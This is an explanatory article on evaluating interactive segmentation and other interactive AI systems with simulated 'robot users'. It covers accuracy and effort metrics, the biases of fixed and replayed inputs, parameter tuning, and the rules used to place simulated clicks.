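# Testing interactive AI systems with simulated users, and how closely the simulated inputs match those of real people

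## Interactive AI systems and the ways to test them

An interactive AI system repeatedly takes input from a person and revises its output after each input. Examples include programs that cut objects out of photographs, dialogue assistants, conversational search engines, and software agents that build a website and then change it at a customer's request. Testing such a system with people is slow and expensive, so many researchers use a simulated user, a program that examines the system's latest output and supplies the next input in a person's place. The program may use rules, statistics or a language model to choose each input. Rule-based simulated users are usually called "robot users", a term from image segmentation, which is also the field with the richest evidence on how such programs compare with people.

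### The interaction loop

In interactive segmentation, a person helps a system separate an object from the rest of an image. Suppose someone wants to cut a dog out of a photograph. She clicks on the dog's back, and the system draws an outline that covers most of the dog but misses the tail and includes a patch of shadow. She clicks on the tail to mark it as part of the object (a foreground click), and the outline grows. She then clicks on the shadow to mark it as not part of the object (a background click), and the outline shrinks there. She stops when she is satisfied with the outline.

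*MMMS* (2025), a paper on segmenting images from several kinds of sensor, defines this loop formally. The system stores its current answer as a mask, a grid with a 1 for each pixel it assigns to the object and a 0 for every other. The mask starts as all zeros. Each click consists of a row, a column and a label, which is plus for the left mouse button and minus for the right. The network computes the next mask from the image, the previous mask and all the clicks so far, so the effect of each click depends on the ones before it.

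Marinov, Jäger and colleagues (2023) report in *Deep Interactive Segmentation of Medical Images* that marking the tumours in one whole-body scan by hand can take up to an hour, and that an interactive system has cut this to around three minutes.

Besides clicking, a user can paint strokes over parts of the object and the background, draw a box around the object, or provide a trimap, which labels every pixel as foreground, background or unknown and leaves the system to work out the unknown ones. Researchers have concentrated on clicks, though people may not prefer them. *BREPS* (2026) cites an earlier study in which users who could choose their form of input circled the object in more than 70% of cases and clicked in fewer than 15%.

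A test also needs a ground truth, a reference mask usually drawn by hand. Any pixel where the system's mask differs from the ground truth is an error, and a connected group of these pixels is an error region. The dog's missing tail is one error region and the patch of shadow is another. The woman with the photograph has no reference mask, only an idea of what she wants. McGuinness and O'Connor, in *Toward Automated Evaluation of Interactive Segmentation*, list four things a person does in the loop: identify the object, mark some first pixels, correct errors, and decide after each correction whether the result will do. Their simulated user skips the first because the ground truth already defines the object.

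### Measuring accuracy

In a 10-by-10-pixel version of the photograph, the dog covers 30 pixels. After the first click, the system marks 26 pixels as dog. Of these, 21 are correct and 5 are shadow, and the 9 pixels of the tail are missing. The second click adds the tail, and the third removes four of the five shadow pixels.

| After click | Missing pixels | Surplus pixels | Pixel error | IoU | Dice |
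|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 5 | 14% | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0 | 5 | 5% | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1% | 0.97 | 0.98 |

Pixel error, also called Hamming error, is the share of all pixels with the wrong label, which is 14 out of 100 after the first click. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of pixels that both masks assign to the object divided by the number that at least one mask assigns to it, or 21 / (21 + 5 + 9) = 0.60. Dice is twice the number of shared pixels divided by the sum of the two masks' sizes, or 42 / (26 + 30) = 0.75. IoU and Dice both range from 0 to 1, and for any single mask, either can be calculated from the other using Dice = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU).

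Pixel error depends heavily on how much of the picture the object fills. If the same dog, with the same faults, were in a photograph of 1,000 pixels, the pixel error would fall to 1.4% while IoU stayed at 0.60. One of the best-known results in the field comes from a user study in *User-centric Learning and Evaluation of Interactive Segmentation Systems* (Kohli, Nickisch and colleagues, 2012), where people most often accepted a segmentation when 1 to 1.5% of its pixels were wrong. That range would not apply to pictures with much smaller objects than those in the study.

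Even on suitable photographs, percentage error is a rough guide to what people mind. Kohli and colleagues note that a cow cut out without one of its legs might have an error of only 0.5% and still look wrong, while a 2% error in a low-contrast area might bother nobody. They built part of this tolerance into their score. An error *e*, in per cent, carries no penalty up to 1.5; above that, the penalty is 5 − 5/(*e* − 0.5)². The penalty is 3.75 for an error of 2.5% and 4.97 for one of 14%, so a very bad result is penalised only a little more than a bad one. McGuinness and O'Connor instead scored the object's border separately, with some leeway for pixels close to the true edge.

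### Measuring effort

A tester can evaluate an automatic system by comparing its one answer for each image with the ground truth. An interactive system returns a series of answers for each image, and their quality depends partly on who is clicking. Kohli and colleagues describe the user's aim as a satisfying result reached "easily and quickly", and note how hard it is to turn that into a formula. Users differ in the inputs they like and the errors they tolerate, and they improve with practice. Anyone designing a score also has to decide how much accuracy is worth how much work. Suppose system A reaches an IoU of 0.86 after two clicks and never gets beyond 0.88, while system B needs five clicks to pass 0.85 and reaches 0.95 after eight. System A is the better choice for making quick collages, but B is probably better for preparing training data for another model.

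The most common measure, the number of clicks (NoC), deals with this by fixing the accuracy and counting the clicks needed to reach it. NoC@90 is the smallest number of clicks that brings the IoU to at least 90%. For the dog, NoC@90 is 3 and NoC@85 is 2. Some objects never reach the threshold, so testers usually stop at 20 clicks and record a failure as 20. If a second photograph needs 4 clicks and a third fails, the average over the three is (3 + 4 + 20) / 3 = 9, although none of them had a count near 9. Some papers therefore also report the share of failures.

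The threshold may also be higher than the accuracy at which people stop. Reen, Borkar and Mahapatra (2026), in *IMVS*, had nine medical residents segment organs and tumours in scans with several systems. The masks that the residents accepted had a Dice score of about 0.885, which corresponds to an IoU of roughly 0.79. NoC@90 counts clicks until the IoU reaches 0.90, so for users like these it would include clicks that they would never make. This result may not apply to photographs, and other work may demand more precision.

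Click counts also ignore how long each interaction takes. Kohli and colleagues found that brush strokes close to an object's edge took people considerably longer than strokes well away from it. This difference can reverse a comparison between systems. On one set of abdominal CT scans in the study by Reen and colleagues, MedSAM needed 13 interactions and ScribblePrompt 20, yet MedSAM took 12.6 minutes and ScribblePrompt 7.8, or about 58 and 23 seconds per interaction. A system that updates faster can also take longer overall. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (Sporring, 2026) describes a 2003 experiment in which ten users reached the target in three to four minutes with the algorithm that updated more slowly after each correction, and in more than ten minutes with the one that updated faster.

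Some researchers convert clicks into seconds. *Open ultrasound foundation model for robust segmentation and clinical measurement* (2026) counts 4 seconds for a box and 2 for each click, so a box and three corrective clicks count as 10 seconds. These fixed times distinguish boxes from clicks, but when only clicks are used, the total is just the number of clicks multiplied by a constant. They also omit the time a clinician spends searching for the error, moving through the scan, adjusting the contrast and switching between tasks, which *From Few-Shot Segmentation to Clinician-in-the-Loop Medical Image Analysis* (2026) lists as missing from most simulated tests.

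### Four ways to run a test

Kohli and colleagues compared four methods of testing an interactive system. The speeds and prices below are theirs.

| Method | Do inputs respond to the system's output? | Speed | Price | Chief weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed inputs | No | Fast | Very low | The inputs may suit one system better than another |
| User study | Yes | Slow | Very high | Impractical for comparing many versions |
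| Crowdsourcing | Yes | Slow | Modest | Fraud and careless work |
| Simulated user | Yes | Fast | Low | The program may not behave like a person |

In a test with fixed inputs, researchers prepare one set of markings per image and give the same set to every system. Kohli and colleagues made two such sets for 50 photographs, one with about four hand-drawn strokes per image and one with trimaps that left only a narrow band around the object's edge unknown. Anyone can repeat the test with very little effort. But the markings don't change in response to a system's mistakes, so the dog's owner would click on the tail even if the system had already included it.

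A user study includes those responses and is the closest to real use. In McGuinness and O'Connor's study, 20 volunteers each extracted 100 objects, 25 with each of four systems, with a limit of two minutes per object. The volunteers could therefore spend a combined total of nearly 17 hours on each system, not counting recruitment and instruction. Participants also need practice before their speed is a useful measure. A developer who changes one setting has to bring people back, which rules out user studies for choosing among thousands of settings.

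Crowdsourcing pays strangers on the web to do the work. It costs less per person than a laboratory study, but the organiser has to filter out bad work. Antonov, Moskalenko and colleagues (2024) collected 475,544 clicks through a crowdsourcing platform for *RClicks*. When they tested ways of showing people the target, they gave each participant batches of ten images and accepted the clicks only if at least seven of the ten fell inside the object. Large-scale collection is clearly possible, since Benenson and colleagues (2019), in *Large Scale Interactive Object Segmentation With Human Annotators*, obtained 2.5 million masks from human annotators, who worked three times faster than with conventional polygon-drawing tools. Those masks were worth paying for in themselves, but corrective clicks gathered only for a test become much less useful once the system changes because, as Antonov and colleagues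 observe, they would have to be collected again for every method and every round.

A simulated user is a program that supplies inputs in place of a person, while the system still responds to each one. The program compares the current mask with the ground truth and places the next input where the system is wrong, typically in the middle of the largest error region. McGuinness and O'Connor report that their simplest simulator took 17 minutes on a server to test one system on all 100 objects. Five runs of their most elaborate simulator took a little over seven hours in total on a desktop computer. *NegROI* (2026), a paper on segmenting three-dimensional scenes, describes simulated clicks as the standard protocol.

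Testing quickly with simulated users doesn't help if the simulator misrepresents real ones. One of the four simulators that McGuinness and O'Connor tried consistently ranked one system above another, but the results from their volunteers did not support that ranking. They recommended simulation for early development and, where feasible, a study with people for the final comparison.

### Three kinds of agreement

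Whether a simulated user is good enough depends on what it has to match. Input agreement means that its inputs resemble people's in place, type, timing or wording. Result agreement means that systems get about the same scores with it as with people, and rank agreement means only that it puts competing systems in the same order. Suppose people need 6 clicks on average with system A and 9 with system B, while a simulator that always clicks the exact centre of an error region needs 3 and 5. The simulator has rank agreement because A needs fewer clicks in both cases. It lacks result agreement, and a hospital that used its figures to plan staff time would set aside about half of what it needed. If people tend to click nearer the edges, the simulator also lacks input agreement. Close inputs do not guarantee a correct order. If a shift of a few pixels makes a system perform badly, a simulator whose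 clicks land very near people's may still rank that system wrongly. *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) ties validation to the simulator's purpose. For evaluation, it treats the simulator's ability to help identify the better system as a major criterion.

A simulated searcher can rank search systems much as relevance judgements do while writing messages unlike those of real users. *AutoSim* (Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer, 2026) used a simulated searcher to rank twelve retrieval systems and compared the order with one based on official relevance judgements. On a scale where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation, agreement was 0.91 on two yearly test collections and 0.66 on a third. But the searcher's messages averaged 37.5 words when a language model wrote them from a default prompt, compared with 12.8 for real users. Prompted searchers also made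 retrieval look too successful specifically in the cases where real users' queries found little. These differences did not affect the ranking, because it came from a separate component that judged the retrieved passages regardless of how the messages were written.

*SimEval-IR* (Zerhoudi, 2026) found that a simulator that is easier to tell from real users can still be better at ranking systems. Of four simulators tested on one collection of search sessions, the one modelled on language-model behaviour was the easiest for a classifier to tell from real users, yet it ranked ten systems almost perfectly (0.96). A cruder simulator that chose clicks by position alone was harder to tell from real users, but its ranking was no better than chance (−0.07). The ten systems were artificial, made by mixing correct relevance judgements with varying amounts of noise, so the 0.96 may overstate how well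 the simulator would rank real systems that are close in quality.

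## Why a fixed set of inputs misleads

Researchers call testing with fixed inputs "static evaluation". In 2012, Kohli and colleagues called it the most common way to test interactive segmentation, but a poor way to compare new systems. Some of their objections concern badly chosen markings, which a tester could replace, but others apply to any markings chosen in advance.

### Strokes that suit one system better than another

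Researchers usually draw the markings themselves, and these may not look like a user's. When Kohli and colleagues prepared strokes for their 50 photographs, whoever drew them looked at the reference mask and ignored the photograph. A user cutting out a black dog on a dark sofa can see where the edge will be hard to find and may mark that area straight away, but a black-and-white mask doesn't show which parts of the edge are hard to find.

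Their tight trimaps are even less like anything a user would draw. A program shrank and grew each reference mask by 7 pixels, then gave the system the correct label for every pixel outside the band between the two outlines. The system only had to find the edge within that band, which was about 14 pixels wide.

Unrealistic markings can rank systems wrongly because systems respond to them differently. A geodesic (shortest-path) system gives each pixel the label of the nearest stroke, counting a step across a strong change in colour as a long one. Where the colour hardly changes, the border ends up about halfway between the foreground and background strokes. Suppose the dog's true edge is at pixel 50 of such a row, the foreground stroke ends at pixel 40 and the background stroke begins at pixel 60. The halfway point is 50, which is correct. If the foreground stroke ends at pixel 20 instead,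 the halfway point is 40 and the dog loses ten pixels.

A graph-cut system finds the border with the lowest penalty anywhere between the strokes, and the penalty is lower where the border follows a strong change in colour. The strokes don't need to be equally far from the object's edge, but the system tends to make the object too small when little of the foreground is marked.

Couprie, Grady and colleagues (2011), in *Power Watershed*, ran five algorithms on the same 50 photographs with two sets of seeds, the pixels marked in advance. The seeds supplied with the photographs lay roughly the same distance from the true edge on both sides. For the other set, the researchers shrank the foreground seeds heavily, leaving them much deeper inside the object. The table gives each algorithm's boundary error (lower is better) and its average rank over four error measures.

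| Algorithm | Boundary error, even seeds | Average rank | Boundary error, uneven seeds | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 2.82 | 1 | 5.33 | 5 |
| Random walker | 2.96 | 2.25 | 5.12 | 2.75 |
| Maximum spanning forest | 2.89 | 2.5 | 5.11 | 3.5 |
| Power watershed | 2.87 | 3.25 | 4.93 | 2.5 |
| Graph cuts | 3.12 | 5 | 4.70 | 1 |

Shortest paths fell from first place to last, trading places with graph cuts. The margins were narrow, especially with the even seeds, where the Rand index (the share of pixel pairs that two masks group the same way) ranged only from 0.970 to 0.972. The paper gives no error bars. Even so, the reversal is what one would expect from how the two methods work. A researcher who used only one set of seeds could have named either algorithm the best of the five, depending on the set.

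A tester can reduce this problem by using several sets of markings, as Couprie and colleagues did, or by letting the markings differ from system to system. In *Geodesic Star Convexity for Interactive Image Segmentation* (2010), Gulshan, Rother and colleagues criticised tests that relied on seeds made by shrinking and growing the ground truth. They used a robot user to generate a separate series of strokes for each algorithm on 151 images. Averaged over target IoUs from 0.85 to 0.98, three shortest-path systems needed between 15.1 and 17.8 strokes, a graph-cut system 12.4, and the researchers' own system 9.6. They attributed the shortest-path results partly to sensitivity to where the strokes were placed. The images and implementations differed from those of Couprie and colleagues, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other. The robot user also placed its strokes in the middle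 of errors, which may suit some systems better than others.

### What one score leaves out

Even with well-placed strokes, a single mask per photograph doesn't show how much work remains. Suppose a dog covers 100 pixels in a photograph, and systems A and B each find 80 of them from the same two strokes, without marking any pixels outside the dog. Both have an IoU of 0.80. The 20 pixels that A misses form one block, the dog's tail, while the 20 that B misses are in ten separate tufts of fur, two pixels in each. If a click repairs the error region it lands in and changes nothing else, the user needs one click to finish A's mask and ten to finish B's.

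| Clicks after the fixed strokes | IoU of A | IoU of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A person needs one click to get a perfect mask with A, but with B needs five clicks to reach an IoU of 0.90 and ten to get a perfect mask. The static test covers only the first row, where the systems tie. Switching to Dice or pixel error would not separate them, because all three scores depend on the number of wrong pixels, not on how those pixels are grouped.

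A score taken at the end of a long session has a similar weakness. McGuinness and O'Connor therefore reported both the final accuracy of each system and its "integrated accuracy", the average over all steps of the session. When a session ended early, they repeated its last value up to the maximum number of steps. In the example, integrated accuracy over the 11 rows from 0 to 10 clicks is 0.98 for A and 0.90 for B, although both finish with a perfect mask.

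The ranking of two real systems depended on which of these figures was used. With the researchers' simplest simulated user, seeded region growing finished with an average IoU of 0.89, slightly ahead of Simple Interactive Object Extraction (SIOX) at 0.87. But SIOX improved faster at the start and led by 0.80 to 0.77 over the whole session. These gaps are small, but a user who wants a rough cut-out quickly would have a reason to choose SIOX despite its lower final score.

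### Why a recorded session cannot be replayed

McGuinness and O'Connor, who had already run a user study, rejected the idea of recording real people at work and replaying their sessions on other systems, although this would provide many authentic strokes for each object. They accepted that a program could reuse a person's first foreground and background marks, but "all subsequent interactions are reactive". A person makes each later mark to correct an error in the mask on the screen, and that error depends on the system and on the earlier marks.

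Suppose the tester records someone using system B from the example. After the initial strokes, the recording contains ten clicks, one on each tuft of fur. The tester then replays it on system A, which already had all the tufts right and missed only the tail. Every click is still correct, since the tufts are part of the dog, but none of them improves A's result. After ten clicks, A still has an IoU of 0.80 and B has reached 1.00, so the replay makes A look much worse. A person using A would have clicked on the tail and finished with that one click.

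Recording the session on A instead produces the opposite bias. The only click is on the tail, which corrects none of B's mistakes. Each recording favours the system it was made on, because its clicks correct that system's mistakes. The same problem arises when comparing two versions of one system, since a changed setting can remove some errors and introduce others.

Kohli and colleagues describe a user as a rule for choosing the next marks, which in simplified notation is

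next marks = *s*(photograph, ground truth, marks so far, current mask).

Recorded marks stay the same whatever the current mask looks like. This does no harm at the first step, when there is no mask yet, but it can matter at every later step. The same is true of a chatbot test in which all the user's messages are prewritten.

The mask affects more than where people place their marks. McGuinness and O'Connor observed that people tend to use larger brushes for larger errors. People also look at the result to decide when to stop, so the length of a recorded session depends on the system used. Some volunteers made dozens of marks on a single object, so the reusable part of a session can be very small.

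Even the first mark may depend partly on the system. Kohli and colleagues point out that people learn how an algorithm behaves and adjust to it. After a week with a geodesic system, a user may have learned to place the first strokes evenly on both sides of the edge, and those strokes would poorly represent what a graph-cut user does. McGuinness and O'Connor's exception for first marks is therefore safest with people who are new to the system.

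### Tuning a system with fixed inputs

Developers also use test scores to choose a system's settings, so a misleading test could lead them to choose poor settings. Kohli and colleagues examined this with GrabCut, a graph-cut system, and an improved version that deletes small patches of foreground disconnected from the rest of the object.

Both systems choose a mask by minimising a total cost. A pixel adds to the cost when its colour fits its label badly. Two neighbouring pixels with different labels add

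[flat weight + contrast weight × exp(−β × *d*²)] / *r*,

where *d* is the difference between their colours and *r* the distance between them. The flat weight makes every piece of border expensive. The contrast weight makes a border more expensive where the colours on its two sides are similar. A third setting, the fall-off weight, controls how quickly this extra cost shrinks as the colours become more different: β is half the fall-off weight divided by the image's average *d*². For two neighbours with an average *d*², a fall-off weight of 2.21 leaves about 33% of the contrast cost, and a fall-off weight of 9.73 leaves less than 1%.

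The researchers tried 30 values for each weight while holding the other two constant. They chose the best value by leave-one-out testing, which estimates how well a setting chosen on all but one photograph works on the one left out. They did this with the tight trimaps, the hand-drawn strokes, and a robot user that started from those strokes and added up to 20 dots, each in the middle of the largest error region. The test error in the last column is the penalty for wrong pixels, averaged over the strokes of a session.

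| System | Inputs used for tuning | Contrast weight | Flat weight | Fall-off weight | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improved GrabCut | Tight trimap | 0.07 ± 0.09 | 4.39 ± 4.40 | 9.73 ± 7.92 | 1.04 |
| Improved GrabCut | Fixed strokes | 0.22 ± 0.52 | 0.47 ± 8.19 | 3.31 ± 2.13 | 1.19 |
| Improved GrabCut | Robot user | 0.03 ± 0.03 | 4.31 ± 0.17 | 2.21 ± 3.62 | 1.00 |
| GrabCut | Tight trimap | 0.07 ± 0.09 | 4.39 ± 4.40 | 4.85 ± 6.29 | 1.52 |
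| GrabCut | Fixed strokes | 0.57 ± 0.90 | 5.00 ± 0.17 | 1.10 ± 0.96 | 1.46 |
| GrabCut | Robot user | 0.24 ± 0.03 | 4.72 ± 1.16 | 1.70 ± 1.11 | 1.38 |

Tuning with the robot user gave the lowest test error for both systems. For improved GrabCut, the error was 4% lower than with the tight trimap and 16% lower than with the fixed strokes. For ordinary GrabCut, it was 9% and 5% lower. The paper's table gives no uncertainty for these errors. The choice of system mattered more than the tuning, since even the worst-tuned improved GrabCut (1.19) had a lower error than the best-tuned ordinary one (1.38).

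The weights are much less certain. The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations, and a large one means that quite different values would have worked about as well. For improved GrabCut, the fixed strokes gave a flat weight of 0.47 ± 8.19, which provides almost no guidance. The ranges for the fall-off weight from the tight trimap and the robot user overlap, even though the values, 9.73 and 2.21, are far apart. For some weights, including the contrast weight in both systems, the robot user gave much smaller standard deviations than the fixed inputs.

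Kohli and colleagues drew particular attention to the contrast weight in improved GrabCut. An earlier group had tuned a system by averaging its performance over two fixed trimaps, which makes sense only if the best value for real use lies between the best values for the two trimaps. The robot user's value of 0.03 was lower than both fixed-input values. This is weak evidence against averaging, because 0.03 and the fixed-input value of 0.07 are well within each other's uncertainty. In ordinary GrabCut, the robot user's value of 0.24 did fall between the fixed-input values of 0.07 and 0.57.

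The test errors also depend on who supplied the inputs during testing. The robot user almost certainly did, which would have given the settings tuned with it an advantage, because they were tested on the same kind of input. Kohli and colleagues do not state outright that the robot user supplied the test inputs, and neither do two earlier accounts of the work, Nickisch, Kohli and Rother's *Learning an Interactive Segmentation System* (2009) and a conference paper of the same title by Nickisch, Rother and colleagues (2010). But the 2009 report plots test error for all three kinds of tuning as the number of strokes rises from 0 to 20. A fixed trimap would give one error per photograph rather than a curve, and the robot user was the only source of additional strokes in the tuning experiment. The researchers also ran a separate study with people, but it tested each system with only one group of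 settings, so it could not show which method of tuning suits people best.

The 2009 report also contains a result less favourable to the robot user. For improved GrabCut, Nickisch and colleagues found that the robot-tuned settings gave the lowest error on the current mask alone, at 0.321, compared with 0.379 for the fixed strokes and 0.416 for the tight trimap, each with a standard deviation of about 0.13. When they added up the penalty over the session, the order reversed, with the tight trimap best at 0.820, followed by the fixed strokes at 0.984 and the robot user at 1.007. These had standard deviations of about 0.17. They remarked that the robot-tuned settings grew stronger as the session went on, which would explain why those settings did better late in the session than overall. The 2010 and 2012 papers list the same learned weights but give test errors of 1.04, 1.19 and 1.00 for what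 appears to be the same kind of session-wide measure, without explaining the change.

A second experiment used a max-margin method, which adjusts all the weights together so that the correct mask scores clearly better than wrong ones. The researchers alternated between learning the weights and letting a robot user add a stroke. In the 2009 report's test on the 50 photographs, the weights after 25 strokes differed very little from those at the start, and the researchers suspected that their simplified system was the cause. The 2010 paper reports a clearer benefit on 200 small artificial images, where a robot user placed 50 strokes at random. The tuning results are much weaker evidence against fixed inputs than the replay problem, which follows from how people use these systems.

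### Where fixed inputs are good enough

Fixed inputs take little computation. Trying 30 values for each of three weights on 50 photographs means computing 4,500 masks per system. A robot user that adds 20 dots to each photograph raises this to more than 90,000, and Kohli and colleagues kept to about 20 dots because of the running time. Repeatability is a smaller advantage, since a robot user that follows a strict rule also makes the same marks whenever the system and photograph are the same.

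Fixed inputs also have an advantage over a robot user, because every system receives exactly the same marks, so any difference between the masks must come from the systems. Couprie and colleagues could link their reversed ranking to the seeds because they ran the same algorithms on the same photographs with both sets of seeds. Once a robot user starts correcting errors, two systems receive different marks, and it is harder to tell whether one did better because of its algorithm or because its early mistakes happened to lead to more useful corrections.

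The replay problem does not arise for a system that takes one input and allows no corrections. McGuinness and O'Connor describe a test of such programs, which outline the carotid artery in ultrasound images from a single marked point. The testers placed the point at many positions on a grid over the artery and measured how much the outline depended on the position. Such a test can be thorough with fixed inputs alone, as long as the grid covers the places where people would click.

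Fixed inputs can fairly test an interactive system's first mask if they resemble people's opening marks and the tester tries more than one set. They can also open a simulated session. To check whether their opening strokes had influenced the tuning, Kohli and colleagues started again with none, let the robot user place 60 dots, and obtained similar weights. Gulshan and colleagues also began with fixed strokes, one foreground and three background, chosen by hand for each image, and left all the corrections to the robot user.

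## The rules a robot user follows

A robot user follows a rule that chooses the next marks based on the photograph, the ground truth, the marks so far and the current mask. Kohli and colleagues used the same kind of rule, which machine learning researchers call a policy, to describe a person. Amrehn, Strumia and colleagues list five inputs instead of four in *Interactive Neural Network Robot User Investigation for Medical Image Segmentation* because they count foreground and background marks separately.

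Most rules use only some of this information. The centre-click rule, the usual choice in tests, compares the mask with the ground truth but doesn't use the image, so it treats a faint edge like a sharp one. Some robot users, which Marinov and colleagues call "non-iterative", don't use the mask either. They generate all their inputs at once from the ground truth, and the system makes a single prediction. This can be useful for training a network on thousands of images, but in a test it provides only a fixed set of markings drawn by a program.

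### A session from start to finish

McGuinness and O'Connor wrote out the whole session as an algorithm:

1. Mark some pixels inside the object as foreground and some outside it as background, using the ground truth.
2. Compare the system's mask with the ground truth to find the missed pixels (in the object but not in the mask) and the surplus pixels (in the mask but not in the object).
3. Stop if the remaining errors are too small to matter.
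4. Otherwise, mark some missed pixels as foreground or some surplus pixels as background, let the system update its mask, and return to step 2.

Step 4 allows only one kind of mark at a time because the volunteers in their user study had the same restriction.

Researchers start the session in different ways. McGuinness and O'Connor mark the middle of the object and the middle of the background. *RBA* (2026), a paper on outlining blood vessels in eye scans, uses a single foreground click inside the thickest vessel. *Open ultrasound foundation model for robust segmentation and clinical measurement* starts with either a random point or a slightly shifted box. *SelectAnyTree* (2026), which separates individual trees in laser scans of forests, gives every system the same central first click. Using the same click makes scores comparable between papers, but the paper describes it as a best-case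 placement, not a model of where a person would click.

The strictest way to end a session is to wait until the mask matches the ground truth exactly. McGuinness and O'Connor found that under this rule their program often spent a long time correcting tiny errors along the object's border. Because the true border is uncertain, they made the program stop once every missed pixel lies on the object's inner border and every surplus pixel lies on its outer border. The program would therefore stop if the mask missed a one-pixel strip all the way round the dog, but would continue if the mask had a one-pixel hole in the dog's side.

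If a click doesn't change the system's mask, a deterministic rule clicks the same pixel again, and the session might never end. McGuinness and O'Connor prevent this by requiring systems to be "well-behaved", meaning that a marked pixel always keeps the label the user gave it. A developer can enforce this by overwriting those pixels in the system's output. Each correction then permanently fixes at least one wrong pixel, so the loop must end. The robot user in *RBA* instead avoids a 7-by-7-pixel window around every earlier click, and picks a random wrong pixel if all remaining errors are inside these windows. Most testers also limit the number of steps.

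### Choosing the largest error

To find the centre of an error region, a program uses a distance transform to compute how far each pixel in the region is from the nearest pixel outside it. The centre is the pixel with the largest distance. Kohli and colleagues chose this point because people find it hard to mark pixels at an object's boundary, where they have to be very precise.

Suppose the mask misses two patches of the dog, a strip of 2 by 8 pixels and a block of 3 by 3. Their distance transforms are:

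```
Strip                 Block
1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1       1 1 1
1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1       1 2 1
                      1 1 1
```

The strip is larger in area (16 pixels to 9), but the block is deeper (2 to 1). A robot user that chooses by area clicks somewhere in the strip, while one that chooses by depth clicks the centre of the block. Choosing by area also requires a way to break ties, because all 16 pixels of the strip are equally deep. A program that takes the first pixel in reading order would click the strip's top left corner.

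Researchers use both versions. Kohli and colleagues find the largest connected region and then its deepest pixel. *SAMI3D-DW* (2026), a paper on three-dimensional medical scans, does the same, following the rules of a 2025 segmentation challenge. McGuinness and O'Connor choose by depth in their simplest strategy, and *RBA* does too, using a rule from earlier work by Sofiiuk and colleagues.

In *UniPro* (2026), another medical paper, the robot user chooses the largest region but clicks its centroid, the average position of its pixels. A centroid can fall outside a curved region. If the dog's missing tail curls around a patch of carpet, the centroid may be on the carpet, and a foreground click there would label carpet as dog. Marinov and colleagues describe a fix from a system called DINs. If the centre lies outside the error, the program thins the region to its centre line and clicks the nearest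 point on that line.

The choice between area and depth can change a system's score. Suppose the dog covers 100 pixels, the two patches are the only errors, and each click repairs the region it lands in. The IoU starts at 0.75. The first corrective click raises it to 0.91 if chosen by area, but only to 0.84 if chosen by depth. The system needs one corrective click to reach 0.90 under the area rule and two under the depth rule. Both *NegROI* and *UniPro* describe their procedures as standard, so anyone comparing click counts between papers has to check which rule each paper used.

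Neither version is clearly better. A sliver one pixel wide around a disc 100 pixels across contains about 310 pixels, while a missing ear of 15 by 15 contains 225. Choosing by area could therefore put a click on the sliver while the ear is still missing. Choosing by depth avoids this, but it would leave long, thin errors until late in the session, which matters if the object is a network of fine blood vessels.

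### Five policies compared

Kohli and colleagues tested the centre-click rule against four alternatives on their 50 photographs. As in the tuning experiment, each robot user added 20 dots to the hand-drawn strokes. The program drew dots with a radius of up to 4 pixels, shrinking them near a boundary so that none crossed it.

| Policy | Where the next dot goes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Anywhere in the image | Poor |
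| Model uncertainty | The pixel whose label the system is least sure of | Poor |
| Region of influence | The pixel where a dot would change the most labels | Poor |
| Centre | The deepest pixel of the largest error region | Only marginally worse than the best |
| Greatest error reduction | The pixel where a dot would remove the most errors | Best |

The last policy tries a dot at every pixel and keeps the one that helps most. The largest photographs measured 241 by 161 pixels, so a single dot could require nearly 39,000 trial segmentations. The researchers could run this many only with a simplified version of GrabCut, which learns the object's colours once from the opening strokes and so needs little computation to update its mask. Even this policy is greedy, meaning it picks the best next dot without considering later ones. Planning two dots together would mean testing about 1.5 billion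 pairs.

The poor result for model uncertainty was surprising because an earlier system had used its own uncertainty to suggest where users should scribble. Kohli and colleagues offered two explanations, though they didn't test them separately. One is that a dot may provide more information where the system is certain but wrong than where it is unsure. If the system has confidently labelled the dog's white tail as background, a dot on the tail corrects an error that would otherwise remain. A dot changes less on a blurred edge, where the two labels were almost equally likely.

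The other explanation is that the mask with the lowest total cost under the system's cost function is often wrong. Making the system more certain may then only make it more certain of a wrong answer. The simplified system always found the lowest-cost mask, so its mistakes came from the cost function and not from an incomplete search.

The centre rule performed almost the same as the greedy policy and needs much less computation, which supports using it, but only for this kind of system. Kohli and colleagues warn that the result may not hold for geodesic systems, which are more sensitive to where a stroke lands. *NegROI* describes its simulated clicks as approximating a user who always clicks "the most informative mistake". This fits the greedy policy better than the centre rule, which doesn't take a click's effect into account. Kohli and colleagues preferred the centre rule partly because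 a novice doesn't know how the system will respond either. They also doubted that a real user could find the best position, as the greedy policy does.

### From dots to strokes

McGuinness and O'Connor developed four strategies, beginning with dots and working towards the lines and curves that people tend to draw.

Strategy 1 marks a round blob at the deepest wrong pixel. The blob's radius is half that pixel's depth, so larger errors get larger blobs, up to the 20-pixel limit of the volunteers' tool. In the example, the centre of the block has a depth of 2, so the blob has a radius of 1 and covers the centre and its four nearest neighbours. If the block is then correct, only the strip remains wrong. Strategy 1 marks every pixel that ties for deepest, so it covers all 16 pixels of the strip in one step, which a person clicking with a mouse would not do.

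Strategy 1 also makes the same marks every time, whereas two people rarely mark an object identically. Strategy 2 therefore chooses the pixel at random, with deeper pixels more likely:

probability of pixel *x* = *D*(*x*) / sum of *D* over all candidate pixels

*D*(*x*) is the pixel's depth. The depths in the two patches add up to 26, so the centre of the block has a probability of 2/26 and every other pixel 1/26. The strip's 16 pixels have a total probability of 16/26, about 62%. McGuinness and O'Connor ran this strategy five times on each object to imitate different users.

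Strategy 3 draws a stroke. It selects a starting pixel in the same random way, discards all candidates that are not connected to it, and selects an end pixel from the rest. A straight line between the two could leave a curved error region, so the program uses Dijkstra's algorithm to find the shortest path that stays inside. It links each wrong pixel to its eight neighbours, counting a horizontal or vertical step as length 1 and a diagonal step as length √2. The narrowest place along the path determines the width of the whole stroke.

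Shortest paths cut corners, so these strokes often pass very close to the edge of the region. Strategy 4 corrects this by making steps towards the middle cheaper:

cost of a step from *x* to *y* = length of the step × exp(−*D*(*y*) / greatest depth in the region)

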